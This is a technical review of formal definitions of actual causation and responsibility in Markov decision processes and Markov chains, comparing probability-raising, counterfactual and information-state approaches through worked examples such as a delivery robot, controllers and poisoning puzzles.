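Using the equal mixture doesn't change the result, since 0.3 exceeds the average of 0.3 and 0.1 exactly when it exceeds 0.1. The test therefore just compares two interventional probabilities. It shows that the ramp is the riskier route, which we already knew, but not that the ramp made the difference on this run. It also requires that the agent can't return to s, which rules out some of the electric taxi's decisions, because the taxi can come back to the charging station with a full battery any number of times.

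### Checking a candidate and finding a cause

There are infinitely many policies, so no program can test them one by one, and testing only the deterministic ones isn't enough. In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, action α leads straight to the outcome, while action β leads to state c with probability 1/2, and c leads to the outcome with probability 1/2. A policy that always takes β satisfies the condition for c, because reaching c raises the probability of the outcome from 1/4 to 1/2. The condition doesn't apply to a policy that always takes α, because that policy never reaches c. But a policy that chooses between α and β by tossing a fair coin reaches the outcome with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. This is higher than the probability of reaching the outcome from c, which is 1/2, so c is not a cause.

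For a single state c, the algorithm looks for the policy most likely to break the condition:

1. Compute w, the lowest probability of the outcome that any policy can achieve from c.
2. Change the MDP so that c leads to the outcome with probability exactly w, and compute q, the highest probability of the outcome that any policy can achieve from the start.
3. If q is less than w, c is a cause. If q is greater than w, it is not.
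4. If they are equal, delete every action that does not achieve the maximum. If the agent can still reach c, it is not a cause; otherwise it is.

For the original robot on the ramp, w and q are both 0.3, and the robot reaches the ramp by the maximising action, so the ramp is not a cause. For the robot that has just received a loose parcel, w is 0.3, because the best policy takes the corridor. The highest overall probability is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.22, which is less than w, so the loose parcel is a cause under every policy. For the robot already in the corridor with a loose parcel, w and q are both 0.3, but the maximising policy always takes the ramp and never reaches the corridor, so that state is also a cause.

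This algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Running it on each state in a set C checks the strict condition. The global condition is harder to check because the states in C can compensate for one another. Baier and colleagues represent a policy that violates the global condition as a solution to a system of quadratic inequalities, whose variables are the expected numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. This puts the problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The policy that serves as the proof needs to store only whether C has been reached.

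| Task | Strict causes | Global causes |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any cause exists | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Check a given set | Polynomial time | In coNP; polynomial time for Markov chains |
| Compute the quality of a given cause | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Find a cause with the best recall | Polynomial time | Polynomial space; NP-hard to decide whether a given recall is achievable |
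| Find a cause with the best f-score | Polynomial space; polynomial time for Markov chains | Polynomial space; NP-hard to decide whether a given f-score is achievable |

Recall and f-score measure how good a cause is. Finding the best global cause is hard because a state that fails on its own, like c₂, may pass in combination with others, so the search may have to cover sets of states. These results are for outcomes defined as reaching certain states. Baier and colleagues also allow outcomes that depend on the whole path, and checking a strict cause is then in coNP as well.

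### True and false alarms

An outcome can have several causes, and some are much more informative than others. Baier and colleagues compare them by treating a cause as an alarm that goes off when the agent enters one of its states. Suppose the robot that mixes its routes equally makes 20 trips, and that the results match the probabilities exactly. It takes the ramp ten times and falls three times, which makes three true alarms and seven false ones. It takes the corridor ten times and falls once, which is a missed outcome. The four measures are:

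- precision, the share of alarms that the outcome follows: 3/10;
- recall, the share of outcomes that an alarm precedes: 3/4;
- coverage ratio, the number of outcomes with an alarm divided by the number without: 3/1;
- f-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + missed outcomes): 6/14.

The table adds the causes from the chain with c₁ and c₂, using 12 runs.

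| Alarm | True | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | Coverage ratio | f-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on the ramp | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.43 |
| c₁ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.80 |
| c₁ or c₂ | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 5 | 0.71 |

Adding c₂ covers one more outcome but also produces three false alarms, so recall rises and the f-score falls. The best cause by recall is always also the best by coverage ratio.

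In an MDP these numbers depend on the policy, and Baier and colleagues take the worst case. Recall and f-score are therefore both 0 if some policy can bring about the outcome without ever entering the cause. Otherwise they can still be low. For example, the loose parcel has a worst-case recall of 0.06/0.22, or about 0.27, under a policy that takes loose parcels through the corridor and secure ones up the ramp.

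One can find a strict cause with the best possible recall by collecting every state that is a strict cause by itself and keeping those that the agent can enter before any of the others. For the robot with the parcel sensor, this leaves only the moment when it receives a loose parcel. The result may not have the best f-score, because an early alarm can be less precise than a later one. In another example from Baier and colleagues, four of every eight runs pass through state s₁, and three of those continue to s₂ and then to the outcome. Two of the other four runs reach the outcome another way. Both states have a recall of 3/5, but s₁ has a precision of 3/4 and s₂ has a precision of 1. The method chooses s₁, with an f-score of 0.67, although s₂ scores 0.75. An operator might still prefer s₁ because it leaves more time to intervene.

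### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

These algorithms take the transition probabilities as known, but engineers usually have to estimate them. Oura and Ito (2025), in *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*, let the transition probabilities depend on parameters that follow some distribution. A set C may be a strict cause for some parameter values and not for others, so they estimate the probability that it is one:

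1. Draw N parameter values at random, each of which gives an ordinary MDP.
2. Run Baier and colleagues' algorithm on each MDP, and count the number k in which C fails.
3. Convert k into a lower bound t on the probability that C is a cause, with confidence β. If k is 0, then t = (1 − β)^(1/N). If k is between 1 and N − 1, t is the solution of (1 − β)/N = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i)(1 − t)ⁱ tᴺ⁻ⁱ. If C fails every time, t is 0.
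4. From the causes found in the samples, choose a collection that includes one with the best recall for every sample, and from which nothing can be dropped without losing this property.

In a small example with 1,000 samples and 99 per cent confidence, one set was a cause in every sample and had a bound of 0.995. Another was a cause in only two samples and had a bound of about 0.000004. The method reported only the first set, because that set had the best recall in every sample.

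Sampling does not make the ramp a cause at the original fork. Whatever the two fall probabilities are, the riskier route ties with the policy that always takes it, so neither route is ever a cause. With the two-copy construction, the method would estimate the probability that the ramp is the riskier route. If the fall probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed, from 0.15 to 0.45 for the ramp and from 0 to 0.2 for the corridor, that probability is about 0.98. With 100 samples, the lower bound at 99 per cent confidence could not exceed 0.955, even if the ramp were the riskier route in every sample.

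Oura and Ito tested the method on a simulated robot in a 10-by-10 grid with three obstacles. The robot could enter a forbidden area from below, with a probability between 0.45 and 0.6, or from the top, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. Which cells were causes depended on which entrance was more dangerous. An analysis that used only the average parameter values found the causes for the case where the top was more dangerous and missed those for the other case. Under the uniform distributions they used, the lower entrance is more dangerous in one sixth of parameter settings. Their method found both sets of causes from 100 samples. When they required a bound above 0.1, it left out the rarer set, but a method that checked the extreme parameter values kept it.

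They also made a one-way aisle in the grid two-way, and the causes then contained fewer cells. A definition that considers every policy should give this result, because a robot that can turn back is less committed to a bad route. The guarantees hold only if the samples come from the right distribution, which an engineer with a few test runs and a guess about the floor may not know.

### Causes as features of a state

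To explain what makes cells dangerous rather than just list them, Schmidt and colleagues look for causes among the variables that describe a state, such as the taxi's position and battery charge. They want to simplify an MDP by merging states that are alike in themselves, so they do not use probability raising, which depends on the path a run has taken. They first solve the MDP and give each state a value, such as the lowest probability of an empty battery that the taxi can achieve from there. They then choose a range of values, such as those of the safest states, as the effect. A cause is a combination of conditions on the variables, none of which can be dropped, that guarantees the effect in every valid state that meets them.

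In the taxi example, one such combination is a charge of at least 1 and both coordinates at least 2, meaning the taxi is at the charging station with some charge left. None of the causes involves the passenger, so states that differ only in whether the taxi has a passenger can be merged.

This approach does identify the ramp as a cause. Suppose the effect is defined as being in a state where the robot can't get its probability of falling below 0.25. Being on the ramp guarantees that effect, so it counts as a cause. But it is a cause of being in danger, not of the fall, and it no longer counts if the analyst sets the limit at 0.35. The approach also can't distinguish the loose parcel from the warning light, because the two always occur together.

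Schmidt and colleagues tried three ways of grouping states. The one-shot method groups states that satisfy the same causes. The iterative method repeats this for successive ranges of values, and the causal-graph method ignores only the variables that appear in no cause. Each merged state needs transition probabilities. One can average those of its members, keep their whole range as intervals, or treat the choice of member as an opponent's move in a game. Averaging can give arbitrarily wrong values, but with intervals or a game, the best and worst cases always enclose the true value.

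In experiments on standard verification models, the one-shot method kept fewer than 20 per cent of the states in 13 of 14 models. The iterative method was more accurate, giving narrow bounds on the value in ten of the 14 and good policies in five. The causal-graph method changed nothing in 38 per cent of the original set of models, because every variable mattered somewhere.

The main drawback is that the analyst has to solve the full MDP before simplifying it, and some searches for causes had not finished after 12 hours. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also took causes from small versions of a model, with around 10,000 states, and applied them to versions with up to about a million. This again reduced the larger models to less than a fifth of their size. The resulting policy was close to optimal on several of them but the worst possible on others.

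## Combining contingencies with probabilities

Suppose the delivery robot has two controllers that can steady it when it starts to tip over, and it falls if neither acts. The weak controller acts first and succeeds with probability 0.5. Its action leaves no time for the backup, which would have succeeded with probability 0.9. On this run the weak controller acts and the robot stays upright. Most people would say that the weak controller saved it, although its action lowered the chance of recovery from 0.9 to 0.5. Definitions that require a cause to raise the probability of its effect, including the strict and global conditions of Baier and colleagues, cannot count that action as a cause.

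The verdict changes if we use a contingency, as the Halpern-Pearl definition does. The backup did not act on this run. If we hold that fixed, the robot recovers with probability 0.5 when the weak controller acts and 0 when it doesn't. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) builds a general definition on this idea.

### An idle backup that improves the odds

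Fenton-Glynn's own example has two gangsters who each order an assassin to shoot a police chief. Its numbers work equally well for the controllers, if we add a safety monitor that sends each of them a command:

- The weak controller obeys its command with probability 0.9, and if it acts, it succeeds with probability 0.5.
- The backup can act only if the weak controller hasn't. It then obeys its command with probability 0.9 and succeeds with probability 0.9.
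- The robot hardly ever recovers by itself, so we can treat that probability as 0.

On this run the monitor sends both commands, the weak controller acts, and the robot recovers. With both commands, the probability of recovery is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531. Without the command to the weak controller it would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and without the command to the backup it would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. So the command to the weak controller caused the recovery even though it made recovery less likely, while the command to the backup made recovery more likely but didn't cause it. Raising the probability of an outcome is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being a cause of it.

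### The definition

Fenton-Glynn's models contain variables, their joint probability distribution, and a function that gives the new distribution after any intervention. X = x is an actual cause of the outcome φ if:

1. PC1: X = x and φ both happened.
2. PC2: we can divide the variables that depend on others in the model into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and choose an alternative value x′ for X and values w′ for W, so that two inequalities hold, where do(x, w′) means that interventions set X to x and W to w′:
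   - (a) P(φ | do(x, w′)) > P(φ | do(x′, w′));
   - (b) P(φ | do(x, w′, z\*)) > P(φ | do(x′, w′)), whichever variables in Z we also set to z\*, the values they actually had.
3. PC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X gives the same probabilities in PC2.

W is the contingency, and Z contains the steps by which the cause leads to the outcome. Inequality (a) requires the cause to raise the probability of the outcome under the contingency. Inequality (b) checks that the process in Z ran to completion. If we set any of the steps in Z to what actually happened, the outcome must still be more probable than without the cause.

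For the command to the weak controller, let W contain the backup's command, held at "sent", and the backup's action, held at "did not act". Recovery then has probability 0.45 with the command and 0 without it, so (a) holds. If we also set the weak controller to "acted", as it actually did, the probability of recovery is 0.5, which is still above 0. So (b) also holds, and the command is a cause.

The command to the backup passes (a) if we imagine that the weak controller did not act, because recovery then has probability 0.81 with the command and 0 without it. But it fails (b), because the backup did not actually act, and once we set the backup to "did not act", the probability of recovery with the command is also 0. No other contingency helps, because the command can affect the robot only through the backup's action.

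### The ramp again

The definition uses interventions instead of conditional probabilities, so it also works for an agent that never varies its actions. Forcing the robot to take the ramp makes a fall more probable than forcing it to take the corridor, so taking the ramp is a cause of the fall even for a robot that always takes it. If the robot takes the corridor and falls, taking the corridor is not a cause. The definition can also distinguish a loose parcel from a warning light that always comes on with it, provided the model has a variable for each, because forcing the light off does not affect the parcel.

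But in a model with only Route and Fall, the ramp is a cause of every fall on the ramp, including any the robot would also have had in the corridor.

When an agent has more than two options, whether its action caused an outcome can depend on which alternative the action is compared with. Fenton-Glynn imagines a patient who recovers with probability 0.1 after no medicine, 0.9 after one dose and 0.5 after two. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. This satisfies PC2 because recovery is more likely with two doses than with none, but few people would say without qualification that the second dose helped. Fenton-Glynn therefore suggests stating the alternative, so that giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one did not. Likewise, if the robot could also have taken a staircase with a fall probability of 0.6, taking the ramp rather than the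 corridor caused the fall, but taking the ramp rather than the stairs did not.

### Processes that fizzle out

A process that depends on chance can stop before it produces anything, even if nothing interferes with it. Fenton-Glynn follows the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer in calling this fizzling. Suppose the monitor sends both commands, neither controller obeys, and the robot steadies itself by rare luck. Both commands still pass (a), but neither caused the recovery. Inequality (b) gives the right answer because, with the weak controller set to "did not act" and the backup idle, recovery is no more probable than it would have been without the command.

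The same condition can rule out the ramp as a cause if the log is detailed enough. Suppose a badly stowed parcel topples the robot with probability 0.1 on either route. On the ramp the wheels also slip with probability 2/9, and a slip always ends in a fall. The overall fall probability on the ramp is still 1 − 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.3. If the log records a slip, the ramp is a cause of the fall. If it records no slip, the probability of a fall on the ramp without a slip is 0.1, the same as in the corridor, so (b) fails and the ramp is not a cause. About 26 per cent of falls on the ramp would happen without a slip.

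Fenton-Glynn uses fizzling to argue against a rival extension of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which Twardy and Korb published in *Actual causation by probabilistic active paths* (2011). Their account replaces PC2 with three requirements:

- Under the contingency, changing X changes the probability of the outcome, in either direction.
- With X at its actual value, moving W from its actual values to the contingency leaves the probability of the outcome unchanged.
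- Under the contingency, it also stays unchanged if we give any of the intermediate steps back the probability distribution they would have if we had set only X.

The third requirement uses a "soft" intervention, which gives a variable a distribution instead of a single value. The test therefore depends on how likely the weak controller was to act, but not on whether it did. In the run where neither controller acts, the weak controller's command still raises the probability of recovery from 0 to 0.45 with the backup idle. Restoring the controller's 0.9 chance of acting does not change this, so the command counts as causally relevant to a recovery it did not contribute to.

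The account can also miss a real cause. Suppose the weak controller ignores its command, and the backup acts and saves the robot. If we hold the weak controller at "did not act", the backup's command gives a recovery probability of 0.81. But if we had set only that command, the weak controller would usually have acted, and the backup would have acted with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Restoring this probability lowers the chance of recovery to 0.081, so the command fails the third requirement. The command is a cause under Fenton-Glynn's definition, because recovery has probability 0.9 once the backup has acted and 0 without the command.

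Twardy and Korb aim to define causal relevance, which is broader than actual causation, and they accept that a full account also needs a theory of causal processes. But Fenton-Glynn's objection does not depend on that difference, because Twardy and Korb meant their second and third requirements to ensure that the process was complete. Twardy, Korb and colleagues had already conceded in *Token causation by probabilistic active paths* (2005) that an earlier version of the account failed on some counterexamples by the philosopher Eric Hiddleston.

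### Cases still in dispute

One disagreement is about a hiker who sees a boulder falling, ducks and survives. In Twardy and Korb's version, the hiker is certain to survive if no boulder falls. If one does, the probability of survival is 0.8 if the hiker ducks and 0.01 if not. They count the boulder as an actual cause of the survival, citing the phrase "survived despite the boulder" as evidence that it played a part. Under Fenton-Glynn's definition, the boulder is not a cause, because it lowers the probability of survival whether or not the hiker ducks. Both sides agree on the probabilities, so the dispute is partly about the word "cause".

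Some definitions also count events that hardly matter as causes. Suppose a measure passes if a machine counts at least one vote in favour, and the machine miscounts each such vote with probability 0.1. If ten people vote in favour, the tenth vote raises the probability of passing by less than one in a billion. Fenton-Glynn's definition still counts that vote as a cause, as does any other that accepts every increase, however small. Twardy and Korb allow a minimum increase, ε, but the problem remains because an analyst can imagine that most of the others voted against, where the tenth vote matters much more. They conclude that a yes-or-no verdict needs a measure of causal strength alongside it.

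Fenton-Glynn's contingencies work as in the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, so the example of the prisoner and the loaded gun is a problem here too. A loaded B's gun, B didn't shoot, and C shot the prisoner. If we imagine that B shot and C didn't, A's loading the gun raises the probability of death from 0 to 1, and the model has no intermediate step that could make (b) fail. Adding a variable for whether B's gun fired a bullet solves this, because the variable's actual value is "no", which makes (b) fail.

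A shorter paper from the same year, Fenton-Glynn's *Probabilistic Actual Causation*, requires such additions. An event is a cause only if it is one in some appropriate model, and a model is not appropriate if adding further suitable variables would overturn the verdict. The model's probabilities must also be objective chances, which is why the paper's main example uses radioactive decay. The robot's model may not meet either standard. If the robot's falls depend on unrecorded wet patches, a model that includes them could show that both floors were wet and that the ramp made no difference.

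The definition also has no ranking of what is normal, so it still counts the bodyguard's unnecessary antidote as a cause of survival. Fenton-Glynn leaves open whether to add such a ranking.

### Turning the definition into a search

Rafieioskouei and colleagues adapt Fenton-Glynn's definition to Markov chains and search for causes automatically. Their input is a chain without loops and a description of the effect E, such as a crash. Their output is a description of the cause C, a set of states. They express the definition in HyperPCTL, a logic that can compare probabilities between different starting states of one chain:

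∃σ ∀σ′: P_σ(¬E U (C ∧ P(◇E) > 0)) > P_σ′(¬C U E), and σ and σ′ agree on W.

Here "A U B" means that A holds until B does, and ◇E means that E eventually happens. The state σ is the root of the "actual world", the tree of all runs that start there, and σ′ is the root of a counterfactual world. Rafieioskouei and colleagues explain the left side as the probability of reaching the effect after the cause, and the right side as the probability of reaching it without the cause.

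They find C with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetical constraints. An unknown function marks which states belong to C. Three sets of equations give each state its probability of reaching the effect and its probabilities for the left and right sides of the formula. Each equation averages over the next states, and the calculation always ends because the chain has no loops. The solver looks for a function that satisfies the inequality.

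Two worlds agree on W if their runs show the same sequence of values for the variables in W, once we delete immediate repetitions. Every run in one tree has to match every run in the other. We can ensure this by splitting the chain into parts that each contain a single sequence, but the number of runs to sort can grow exponentially if paths keep separating and rejoining.

### Checking the mountain car

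The worked example is a car that has to climb out of a valley. From its starting state it moves with probability 0.5 to state s₁, at position 0.3 and still accelerating, and with probability 0.5 to state s₂, at position 0.4 and no longer accelerating. From s₁, the car goes to one state with probability 0.7, where it fails with probability 0.9, and to another with probability 0.3, where it fails with probability 0.2. From s₂ it fails with probability 0.3. Nothing is held fixed, so W is empty. Rafieioskouei and colleagues calculate:

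- failure through s₁: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.345;
- failure without s₁: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

Since 0.345 is greater than 0.15, they conclude that s₁ is the cause.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not follow the formula. The left side of the formula requires only that the car reach C while failure is still possible, and the probability of reaching s₁ is 0.5. The solver's equations also stop at the cause. The verdict on s₁ stays the same, because 0.5 is also greater than 0.15. But s₂ also passes under the formula, since the car reaches it with probability 0.5 and fails without it with probability 0.345. With the intended calculation, s₂ does not pass, because 0.15 is less than 0.345.

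Another problem is that the quantifier "for all σ′" covers every state in the chain, including those where the car has already failed. The right side is 1 in those states, so the inequality can never hold. The example avoids this by starting both worlds from the same state.

Even the intended calculation differs from Fenton-Glynn's. When both worlds start from the same state, it tests whether more than half of all failures pass through C (a coverage ratio above 1, in the terms used for alarms), without forcing the agent to do something else. Suppose the delivery robot takes the ramp on 20 per cent of its runs and the corridor on the rest. It falls on the ramp in 6 per cent of all runs and in the corridor in 8 per cent. The corridor then counts as the cause of falling and the ramp does not, although the robot is three times as likely to fall when it takes the ramp. This doesn't show in the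 mountain-car example because the car is equally likely to reach s₁ and s₂.

### Faster searches on larger chains

Direct solving becomes slow on large chains, so Rafieioskouei and colleagues also use a loop of abstraction and refinement:

1. Group the states by a few conditions, such as "position at least 0.4". The states in a group may have different transition probabilities, so the analyst treats them as alternative actions, which turns the chain into an MDP.
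2. Look for a cause whose lowest possible left side is above the highest possible right side. They prove that any such cause is also a cause in the original chain.
3. If there is none, split one group and try again. They choose either the group with the most actions or the one with the widest range of probabilities of reaching the effect.

For the mountain car, four conditions produce six groups. The group containing s₁ has a failure probability between 0.2 and 0.9. The lowest value of the left side for this group is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is below 0.15, so the group fails the test. Splitting it into its three states isolates s₁, which passes with a value of 0.345. Under the formula as written, the whole group would have passed on the first attempt, with a value of 0.5.

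The table gives times in seconds, averaged over ten runs, for the largest model of each task and for one smaller model.

| Task | States | Direct solving | Splitting by actions | Splitting by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 27,547 | 18 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Lunar lander | 5,670 | 6.6 | 18.6 | 4.0 |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39 | 11 | 9.9 |
| F-16, reach a speed | 13,842 | 9,582 | 634 | 396 |
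| F-16, reach an altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 | 490 | 320 |

Abstraction reduced the time by about 96 per cent on the largest F-16 models, though it sometimes took longer than direct solving on smaller ones. The shape of the chain mattered as much as its size. Direct solving took 37 seconds for a lunar-lander chain with 14,200 states, but more than two and a half hours for the F-16 chain of similar size, which was deeper and had fewer branches.

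In the lunar-lander example, the cause was a state to the right of the landing pad, at a height of 0.6 and with the main engine firing. A similar state, slightly higher and nearer the pad, led to failure with probability 0.76. In the F-16 example, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet. Turbulence took it to a state at 1,293 feet from which it was certain to exceed a limit on G-force. The aircraft had climbed so fast that the autopilot made an abrupt correction. The reported cause combines altitude, airspeed, angle of attack, pitch and G-force. But the angle of attack was also −1.1 in all three alternative states, so it cannot have made the difference.

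These cases show that the search can handle chains with tens of thousands of states, but they are weak evidence about what makes aircraft fail. The original simulators were deterministic. Rafieioskouei and colleagues added noise to the states and generated the transition probabilities from random numbers.

### What the search keeps and what it loses

The search keeps the comparison of probabilities and the idea of holding some variables fixed. It has no counterpart to inequality (b), so it can't detect fizzling. If the car passed through s₁ and then failed for an unrelated reason, s₁ would still count as the cause. The search also has no minimality condition, so the angle of attack stays in the F-16's cause. It weakens PC1 by requiring only that the cause and effect have some chance of occurring together, so it finds a general cause of failure in the chain rather than a cause of one particular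 failure.

Interventions disappear as well, which matters for the weak controller. In the simple version, the backup always acts if the weak controller doesn't, so the chain contains no run in which neither acts. Fenton-Glynn's definition uses an intervention to create that case, but a search through existing runs can't find it. The chain also omits actions that the policy never takes, such as taking the corridor when the robot always chooses the ramp. Rafieioskouei and colleagues leave MDPs for future work.

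They exclude loops on the grounds that two events cannot cause each other. But an agent can return to a state without circular causation, as the electric taxi does whenever it recharges. An analyst can remove such loops by adding the time to each state, but this requires a separate copy of each state for every time step.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues criticise earlier probabilistic methods, including that of Baier and colleagues, because they either lack counterfactual reasoning or do not hold other variables fixed. The second criticism is fair, since probability raising alone cannot identify the weak controller as a cause. The first is less convincing. Baier and colleagues test a cause under every policy the agent might have followed. Their two-copy construction also compares an action directly with its alternatives, which the search through a single chain does not do.

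The mountain-car example doesn't need contingencies either. Reaching s₁ raises the probability of failure from 0.495 to 0.69, so s₁ is already a strict cause in that chain, and the algorithm of Baier and colleagues would confirm this in polynomial time. The two approaches also share some history. Baier and colleagues point out that researchers had already used the same kind of logic to define probabilistic causes in Markov chains, and that those definitions pick out the same causes as their strict ones, except that the earlier causes may include redundant states.

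## Which actions count when the agent would have reacted

If an analyst changes one action early in a run, the agent's policy may produce different actions later. The analyst can either rerun the policy from that point or keep the later actions as they were, and these two choices can give opposite answers.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with 5 units of charge. The ramp uses 3 units and the corridor uses 1. On the last stretch, driving fast uses 5 units and driving slowly uses 3. The robot's policy is to drive fast if it has at least 4 units left and slowly otherwise. Nothing depends on chance. On this run, the robot took the ramp, drove slowly and ran out of charge. If we send it down the corridor and rerun its policy, it has 4 units left, drives fast and runs out again. If we send it down the corridor but keep it driving slowly on the last stretch, it uses 4 units in total and arrives.

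An engineer who can change only the route should rerun the policy, because the real robot would then speed up. But the rerun does not show that the ramp used most of the charge. Under Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, the analyst may try both rerunning the policy (an empty contingency) and holding the later action fixed (a contingency that contains it). Holding the action fixed makes the ramp a cause of the flat battery, although avoiding the ramp would not have helped. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that neither this definition nor the but-for test properly accounts for why an agent acted as it did.

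### The assassin and the bodyguard

The model in their title is an MDP with several agents, each of which sees only part of the state. An agent's information state is the information it uses to choose an action, such as its latest observation or its memory of earlier ones. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each information state.

In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it already contains poison. On this run the assassin poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies.

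Preventing the first poisoning would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have used the second chance. The victim survives only if we set both actions to "don't poison". The but-for cause of the death is therefore both poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second. It seems absurd that leaving the water alone helped to cause a death by poison. At the second chance, we need to prevent an action that the assassin never took but would have taken if stopped the first time. Similarly, the but-for cause of the robot's flat battery is taking the ramp and driving slowly, although driving slowly saved charge.

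The Halpern-Pearl definition gives a better answer here. If we hold the second action at its actual value, the first poisoning is a cause by itself.

The Halpern-Pearl definition does worse when a bodyguard is involved. The bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and it works only if the poison goes into the same drink. The assassin sees where the antidote goes and poisons the other drink. In this run, the antidote goes into the water and the poison into the wine, and the victim dies. Poisoning the wine is a cause under both definitions. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, putting the antidote in the water is also a cause, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had chosen the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

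Ranking worlds by how normal they are doesn't solve this. The victim survives only in worlds where the poison and the antidote are in the same drink, and an assassin who can see the antidote would not normally put the poison there. If we exclude these worlds as less normal than the actual one, the death has no cause, not even the poisoning.

### Causes that depend on what the agent knew

Triantafyllou and colleagues draw two requirements from these cases:

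- Counterfactual eligibility: an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the imagined world where the outcome does not happen.
- Actual cause-witness minimality: if a set of actions is a cause under some contingency, no smaller selection from the cause and the contingency together may also provide a cause with its contingency.

The but-for test violates eligibility in the case of the two chances, because the assassin did nothing at the second chance only once the water already contained poison, and in the imagined world it does not. The Halpern-Pearl definition violates minimality in the bodyguard's case, because the bodyguard's action is a cause only with the assassin's action as its contingency, and the assassin's action is already a cause without the bodyguard's.

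Their own definition satisfies both requirements. Let A and W be two sets of actions, with actual values a and w. Then A = a is an actual cause of the outcome φ under the contingency W = w′ if:

1. A = a and W = w together form a minimal but-for cause of φ, and φ does not happen if we set A to a′ and W to w′.
2. In that imagined world, the agent behind each action in A is in the same information state as on the real run.
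3. In that imagined world, the agent behind each action in W is in a different information state.

The analyst finds a but-for cause and sorts the actions in it by whether the agent would have faced the same situation. The assassin's first action goes into the cause and the second into the contingency. In the bodyguard example, the only but-for cause is poisoning the wine, so the bodyguard is not included. For the robot, taking the ramp is the cause and driving slowly is the contingency. Unlike in Halpern's 2015 version, the contingency can contain values that never occurred, because only the cause has to match what actually happened.

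What counts as a cause under this definition depends on what the modeller puts in the information state. If an agent remembers all its own actions, changing one of them changes every information state that follows. When such an agent acts alone, a cause can therefore contain only the earliest action that the analyst changes, and all the other changed actions must go into the contingency. This means that two bad decisions an hour apart could never be a joint cause, although they could be if the agent forgot its earlier actions.

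### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players holds cards numbered 1 to N. In each round a prize card comes up, everyone plays a card, and the pair with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. One pair were the agents under study, and the other pair, whose play was partly random, were part of the environment. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents had not won and looked for changes to up to four actions that would have made them win. They assumed Gumbel-max noise with known values.

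In one game with N = 5, the prizes came up in descending order, every player matched every prize, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. The search found 19 cause-witness pairs. For example, agent 0 could have won the game for the team by opening with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5. This would have given away the largest prize, but the players' policies depend on who is ahead, so the rest of the game would have gone differently.

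With N = 6, the two agents take 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, the causes found by the Halpern-Pearl definition included two or more ineligible actions, and those found by the but-for test included three or more. The Halpern-Pearl definition also produced at least four non-minimal pairs of a cause and a contingency, in games that mostly had 13 or more causes. The but-for test can't violate minimality because it has no contingencies.

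The experiment then corrected these violations and recalculated how responsible each agent was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest total change for the two agents in any game was 0.5 to 1.12 out of a possible 2, depending on the measure of responsibility. A typical change may be much smaller. The counts can't show which definition is right, since the new definition satisfies the two requirements by design. They do show that the choice of definition matters in ordinary play as well as in stories about poison.

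### Degrees of responsibility and blame

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines the usual measure of responsibility. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the event. If the event is not a cause, its degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning votes has degree 1, because changing any one would change the result. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote matters, so each vote has degree 1/6.

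To apply this to agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues define an agent's degree of responsibility as m/k, where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. If there are several causes, they use the one that gives the largest value. The assassin with two chances has degree 1/2, with one action in the cause and one in the contingency. An assassin who would have given up after the first chance has degree 1, so being more determined to kill halves the assassin's responsibility.

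The 2022 revision prevents this by excluding the agent's own actions in the contingency from k, so the persistent assassin's degree becomes 1/(2 − 1) = 1. It also replaces the single best cause with a weighted average over all causes and witnesses, so an agent with many ways to change the outcome can have a higher degree than one with few.

The weights make a big difference. In the drawn card game, agent 0 could have won the game with one change, while agent 1 needed at least one further change by either player. Applying the formulas to the causes found in that game gives:

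| Measure | Agent 0 | Agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, best cause only | 1 | 0.50 |
| Revised, each distinct cause counted once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Revised, every cause and witness counted equally | 0.32 | 0.61 |

How responsible Agent 1 is depends on whether we measure how easily an agent could have changed the result or how many ways it could have done so. The definition of a cause doesn't determine which measure to use.

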